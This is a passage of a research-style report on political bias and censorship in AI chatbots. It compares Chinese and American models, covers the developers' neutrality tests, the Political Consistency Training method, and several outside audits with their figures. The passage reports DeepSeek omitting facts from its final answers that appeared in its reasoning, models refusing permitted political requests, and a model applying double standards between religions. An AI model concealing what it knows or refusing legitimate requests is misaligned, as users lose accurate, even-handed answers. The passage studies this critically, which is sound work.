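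CEIAS attributes the pattern to China's rules, which require models to recognize sensitive topics. A model trained to give official answers about human rights in China may well have learned to give them whenever human rights come up. But the large differences between four companies under the same law show that the law alone doesn't determine the result. Each question was also asked only once per language, and a single AI judge scored the answers.

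### When the weights leave China

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on a computer abroad. The download includes whatever the developer trained into the weights, but not the filters around the Chinese app, such as a keyword list that stops an answer.

The evidence suggests that much of the censorship is in the weights. CEIAS cites *R1dacted*, which ran DeepSeek-R1 locally and found censorship in the model itself. It also cites Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who found that sensitive facts appeared in DeepSeek's written reasoning but were missing from its final answers. This suggests that the model had learned the facts and had also learned to leave them out.

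CEIAS's own results are weaker evidence on this point because it reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosts, which may add instructions or use modified versions of the models. CEIAS acknowledges that the models might behave differently if run directly.

A company outside China that builds a product on such a model could therefore pass on the model's framings without knowing it. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that uses Alibaba's Qwen. They also report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao. A company could retrain the model to remove such behavior, but it would have to notice the behavior first, and omissions are harder to notice than refusals.

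### The model's origin and the language of the question

Comparing an American chatbot in English with a Chinese one in Chinese changes both the model's country of origin and the language. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) separated the two by giving two American and two Chinese models the same prompts in both languages. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They worded each issue in three ways and combined it with 100 templates for writing requests, such as a letter or the plot of a novel, which made 36,000 prompts for each model across the two languages.

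Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the answers into five levels from "only pro" to "only con", plus refusals. On 500 answers that people had also labelled, it scored 0.81 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. The table below subtracts the percentage of critical answers from the percentage of supportive ones, using Lim and Röttger's figures:

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
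|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +12 | +19 | −22 | +13 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3 | +8 | −28 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −6 | −14 | −18 | +23 |
| Qwen 3 | −6 | −16 | −14 | +28 |

On China issues, switching from English to Chinese made every model more supportive, by 34 points on average. The Chinese models were also more supportive than the American ones, by about 9 points in English and 24 in Chinese. On US issues, a model's origin mattered more than the language. But the US list includes China's panda diplomacy and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, so a positive score doesn't always mean praise for the United States.

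Lim and Röttger compared the two effects with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions *P* and *Q* are:

JSD = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. Averaged over the 60 issues, it was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between origins. The difference was statistically significant but modest, and for most issues the two effects were about the same size. Language mattered most for subjects like Xi Jinping's approach to governance, on which GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral in English and usually supportive in Chinese.

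The study measures stance, and Lim and Röttger acknowledge that their labels miss differences in framing. But it does show that a count of refusals can miss a large shift in stance. DeepSeek-V3 refused only 3.7 percent of Chinese-language requests about China, while its balance of support and criticism moved by 41 points.

### What such comparisons can attribute to law

Lim and Röttger found that the language of the question had a larger effect than the model's origin, while Pan and Xu found the reverse. The findings are compatible because the first study measured support for policies and the second measured refusals. A developer can directly train or filter a model to refuse to discuss a dissident, and the model has the same developer in every language. A model's support for a policy probably depends more on the text it was trained on in the language of the question.

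GPT-4o-mini becomes more favorable to China in Chinese. Chinese state control of the media is a more likely cause than China's rules for AI services, which don't govern how OpenAI trains its models. If media control affects all the models in a comparison by country of origin, the comparison will miss its influence.

The difference between Chinese and American models responding in the same language could come from the law, but also from training data, raters or commercial aims. Lim and Röttger call their findings on model origin descriptive for this reason. Favoritism towards a model's home country also isn't uniform. *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek favors China but also rates some Western leaders highly.

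Pan and Xu tried to narrow down the causes in three ways. First, they asked the same questions in English. The Chinese models refused somewhat less often, but the gap between them and the American models remained much larger than the gap between languages. Second, they compared answers to the 30 least sensitive questions and found much smaller differences between Chinese and American models. This makes a general lack of skill or money an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out gaps in the training text, because Chinese censors have removed text on the sensitive subjects. Third, they tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect on August 15, 2023, and it refused far less often than the later Chinese models. This is consistent with the law having an effect, but it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu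 state that their study doesn't establish causation.

American models also refuse some political requests, although the United States has no comparable law. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude wrote pamphlets criticizing President Trump and King Charles but declined to write them about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's Xi Jinping, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). A model's refusal to criticize Xi is therefore not enough to show that Chinese regulation caused the refusal.

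Better evidence would come from comparing two versions of one model, one with and one without the training its developer added to pass China's assessment. Researchers could ask both the same questions and count refusals, omissions and framings separately. Outsiders rarely have access to both versions. American agencies could get part of the missing information, because M-26-04 lets them ask a vendor what the model's developer changed to comply with another government's rules.

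## Training for neutrality and what audits find

Under memorandum M-26-04, American agencies can ask vendors for political bias test results. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own tests by the end of 2025, and both say their models shouldn't take sides on contested questions. Outside audits differ on whether the models meet that standard. In June 2026, one audit found that 80 percent of answers from the model behind ChatGPT contained only left-leaning arguments. Three months later, another found that ChatGPT's model mostly wrote neutral text.

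### What developers aim for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec, a public document, the company's formal framework for model behavior. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". ChatGPT should therefore describe a dispute without taking a side, but write a one-sided speech for a user who wants one. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) summarizes the aim as objectivity by default, with the user in control.

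The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. The constitution also rules out false balance where the evidence is clear.

Both companies leave the model to decide which questions are contested. Whether rents cause homelessness, for example, is partly an empirical question, and a model could reasonably treat it as settled or as open.

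### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural debates. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from liberal to conservative in wording, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. A language model then grades the answers for five faults, which Particle News' *OpenAI says GPT-5 cuts political bias by 30% in internal tests* lists:

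- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint.
- **Escalation:** matching or amplifying the user's heated language.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** giving one side more attention than another.
- **Unwarranted refusals:** declining a political request without good reason.

GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower on bias than GPT-4o and o3. The Decoder reports that moderate bias appeared mainly in answers to emotionally charged prompts, and that strongly liberal prompts triggered more of it than strongly conservative ones. These results date from October 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times.

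OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users show political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of the political ones. The estimate also depends on a grader that scores one answer at a time and could easily miss a difference in how ChatGPT treats two parties.

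Anthropic's public test gives a model paired requests from opposite sides of a dispute, such as an essay for and an essay against stricter gun laws. The model is even-handed if it helps equally well with both or declines both. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was even-handed in 91 percent of pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in 90 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 82 percent and Grok 4.3 in 53 percent. Grok declined only 10 percent of requests, so refusals can't explain most of its low score.

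Like the paired prompts that M-26-04 suggests, this test doesn't show what a model writes when the user hasn't picked a side.

### Covert bias in matched answers

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, looked for bias that no single answer reveals. When they asked GPT-5.5 for an attack on Christianity, it listed many harms and attributed them to Christian teachings and institutions. When they asked for the same about Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack" and attributed the harms to particular governments, extremists and interpretations. A reader could defend either answer alone, but the difference between them shows bias.

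The team calls this covert political bias and sorts it into seven categories that cover 38 techniques:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Citing only the studies that favor one side |
| Framing and emphasis | Giving one side's arguments more space |
| Linguistic manipulation | Writing "regime" for one government and "government" for another |
| Agency and causality | Blaming one side's failures on character and the other's on circumstances |
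| Sourcing and authority | Calling one side's analyst "respected" and the other's "partisan" |
| Rhetorical deflection | Meeting criticism of one side with a complaint about the other |
| Epistemic double standards | Demanding more proof for one side's claims |

To measure it, the researchers matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as labor unions with the Chamber of Commerce. They asked each model how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five different wordings, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers. An AI judge then produced two scores:

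- **Sentiment consistency:** The judge reads both answers together and rates the difference in their rhetoric as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. A higher percentage means less bias.
- **Helpfulness consistency:** The judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the score is the average.

A model needs to be both even-handed and helpful. If it hedges everything, its answers will be consistent but of little use, and if it adopts whatever view the prompt suggests, they will be helpful but one-sided.

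"Helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name because the average doesn't compare the two sides. A model that helped fully with every left-coded subject and not at all with the right-coded ones would score 50 percent, the same as a model that gave partial help with everything.

Political Consistency Training uses reinforcement learning to raise both scores. The team applied it to Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with about 1,000 prompts based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half the prompts ask how good or bad something is, and the reward depends on how directly the model answers. The other half simply ask the model to "tell me about" a topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one subtly left-wing answer and one subtly right-wing one. A judge places the new answer between the two, and the reward is

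reward = balance × helpfulness

where balance is 4 at the midpoint, 2 for a moderate lean and 1 at either extreme, and helpfulness is 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for a useless one. A balanced, substantive answer earns 4 × 3 = 12. A balanced answer that avoids the question earns only 4, less than the 6 for a substantive answer with a moderate lean. This keeps the model from learning to be neutral by saying nothing.

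| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model beat every commercial one, and its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82 to 98 percent. Because the comparison is with the same model before training, this is good evidence that the method improves what the test measures. But if the judge's three ratings count as 0, 50 and 100 percent, a score of 61.5 means that between 39 and 77 percent of the pairs still showed some bias.

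A system prompt achieved much less. The team gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness before the questions. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, so the average of the two barely changed.

Covert bias also differs from a model's policy preferences. When Phan and colleagues made Qwen choose between US policies, it scored −8.1 before training and −5.0 after, on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. The trained model treated the two sides much more alike but still preferred policies on Biden's side.

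The method takes its idea of balance from two answers that Gemini wrote. The team acknowledges that a lopsided pair would train the model toward a lopsided midpoint. Some of the test pairs are also poorly matched. One compares Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, so a model that adds more warnings about Fuentes may be responding to a real difference between the two men.

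Training for helpfulness rewards a model for directly answering prompts such as "Tell me how bad labor unions are," which assumes that unions are bad. A test of sycophancy could count the same behavior as uncritical acceptance of the user's framing.

### Four outside audits

The *Washington Post* asked several models 30 political questions through their programming interfaces and told them to answer in no more than 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, and only right-leaning ones once. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care. Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers.

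Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time and both sides the other 57 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. Marketing is evidently a poor guide to how a model answers, since even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

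The *Post* took its questions from a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which asked ordinary people to judge the models' slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations comparing anonymous answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the most neutral. On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw a left lean in nearly every model's answer, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

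In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) tested what models write when users ask for help with a text. They collected 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations. They used 1,000 of the templates to test ten models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Another model sorted the texts on the same support-to-opposition scale that Lim and Röttger used.

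When not told to take a side, GPT-4o-mini took the same position in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these and for or against on 111. Some of the 111 are easy cases like racism, but GPT-4o-mini also consistently favored gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided. The ten models were strikingly similar to one another. On 20 issues with matching voter data, scored from −1 to 1, the models differed from Democrats by an average of 0.27 and from Republicans by 0.77. The voters were volunteers on a website, so they may not be typical.

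In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues adapted this method to the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks in neutral, positive and negative versions. Six models produced 148,302 texts in Swedish. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that only Grok stood out.

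GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.2 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five averaged about zero. All six models came numerically closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the center-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

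| Audit | Task | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul | Answer a question in 30 words | A reporter | GPT mostly left, Gemini mostly both sides |
| Polarization Research Lab | Answer a question at greater length | 10,007 Americans | Nearly all models seem left-leaning |
| Röttger and colleagues | Write a text, in English | Llama 3.1 | All models closer to Democrats |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write a text, in Swedish | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Most models near the center, Grok apart |

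### Why the results differ

The test's 30-word limit left little room for a second argument. Anthropic told the *Post* that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more space for context, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. A critic who reran the test on GPT-5.5 with the original instructions got results similar to the *Post*'s. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 percent without the word limit and to 34 percent without any of the instructions.

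The critic also objected to some of the questions, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Rejecting conquest counted as left-leaning, although many Republicans would reject it too. After the critic removed questions like this one, only 16 percent of GPT-5.5's unrestricted answers were purely left-leaning.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is unbiased, because AI judges still found at least some preference for the left in 73 percent of that last set of answers. A model can mention a conservative argument in one sentence and then explain at length why it is weak. The word limit can't be the whole explanation either, because Gemini usually fit both sides into 30 words.

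The type of task matters as much as the length. "Should the electoral college be abolished?" invites a verdict, whereas "write a report on the electoral college" invites a description. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used political quizzes, which force a choice. Small changes in wording can have large effects. In Phan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90 percent on helpfulness when asked to argue that something is good or bad, but 39 percent when asked to "tell me how" good or bad it is.

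Prompt wording may also have helped place the models near the Swedish center. In the neutral version of the Swedish test, a model might have to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is nearly a request for a supportive text. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. Apart from Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), proposals from opposite political sides. A model that supports proposals from both sides will land near the middle overall, even if none of its texts is balanced.

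The distances to the parties have a similar problem. The voting guides score a party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that was neutral on everything would be closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers, regardless of that party's politics. GPT's distances to the eight parties range only from 1.52 to 1.78, which is roughly what neutral texts would produce. Closeness to the Social Democrats is therefore weak evidence of what the models favor.

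The political center differs between countries. Bruinsma's team suggests that models lean towards the Democrats in America but sit near the middle in Sweden partly because Sweden is further left on matters like taxes and welfare. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, issues and prompts. Conclusions can differ even between neighboring countries. Danish researchers tested several chatbots in early 2026 and warned that the chatbots are biased and shouldn't be used for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

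*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, so an audit that uses such a model as its judge could find a left slant in balanced text. The Swedish team has prepared 540 texts for two people to check but hasn't finished that work, so the team's results still depend on Gemini's judgments, including those of texts Gemini wrote.

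Phan and colleagues repeated their scoring with four judges. Their trained model had the best average with every judge, but the ranking of the six commercial models in this check varied. GPT-5.5 ranked first when it was the judge and fourth with each of the other three.

Human judges avoid that problem, but they measure perceived slant, and people may see slant in an accurate answer that they dislike. This is less likely to explain the results of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, because their questions mostly concern values, and Democrats also saw a left lean. But their method measures how answers come across to Americans, and a company could improve that by changing the tone while keeping the same arguments.

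### The death penalty under two methods

The *Post* reported that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty. It counts an answer as left-leaning if it contains only arguments against executions, and judges the model that gave it to be one-sided.

*IssueBench* asked models for many texts on the ethics of the death penalty and subtracted the share of opposing texts from the share of supportive ones. The resulting scores were between −0.51 and −0.47. A score of −0.5 means that the models lean against the death penalty, with between half and three quarters of the texts opposing it and the rest neutral, supportive or refusals.

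A single model could produce both results, depending on how long its answers are. Suppose half its essays on the death penalty are balanced and half oppose it, for a score of −0.5. With a 30-word limit, the model may state only the conclusion it leans toward, and every short answer would then oppose the death penalty. But the two audits tested different models, so some of the difference may come from the models.

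How partisan the models seem again depends on the comparison. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup polls that the *Post* cites, so the models are well to the left of the public on this issue. They are also more opposed than the Democratic voters in *IssueBench*, who were almost evenly split (−0.04). In Sweden, the death penalty isn't among the 107 proposals, and a text against it would hardly seem partisan.

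### Is neutrality possible?

Schaul notes that many scholars think political neutrality is impossible, because a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. For example, when the *Post* asked about conquering territory for resources, Gemini gave a both-sides answer and was the only model to offer an argument in favor. Presenting conquest as one of two reasonable options arguably made it seem more respectable than plainly rejecting it would have.

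Balance is also a framing because someone has to choose the sides. An answer about homelessness could weigh high rents against addiction as causes, or Housing First against compulsory treatment. The first pair leaves out mental illness, and the second shifts the question from causes to policy. Both answers would pass a test that checks for two sides, but they would give readers different ideas of what the dispute is about.

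In Political Consistency Training, the midpoint lies between two texts that Gemini wrote. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before recommending a policy. The developer would still have to choose the target, as with stance-distribution matching.

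On factual matters, balance can mislead. An answer would be wrong if it gave equal weight to the Census Bureau's poverty estimates and the public's mistaken belief that poverty has risen over the long term. Phan's team lists false balance as a form of bias for this reason. Hall told the *Post* that most political questions have no such known answer, so people have to add their values to the facts. A good answer can state what the evidence shows and then explain which values lead people to different policies.

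The best reply to the skeptics is that a developer doesn't need perfect neutrality to remove particular kinds of bias. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fisher and others whose title says that political neutrality in AI is impossible and then offers a way to approximate it. Several partial standards are clear enough to test:

- The model helps equally well with comparable requests from opposite sides, or declines both.
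- It demands the same quality of evidence for a claim whichever party benefits.
- It doesn't volunteer an opinion on a question of values.
- People on each side recognize its description of their view as fair.

None of these standards requires agreement about where the center is. Grok 4.3's score of 53 percent on Anthropic's test is a failure by almost any definition of fairness, and the gap between GPT-5.5's answers on Christianity and Islam would be hard to defend under any political theory. The standards also appeal to users. Hall says people in the study preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position.

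A model that passed all four standards would still have a default framing of homelessness, because each standard concerns how the model treats sides that someone has already identified. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarization at the University of Michigan, told the *Post* that neutrality is only one of the values that matter, and that companies should make their models' values clear so people know what they are using. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that the current lack of good measures effectively leaves tech executives to decide the ideological direction of their models.
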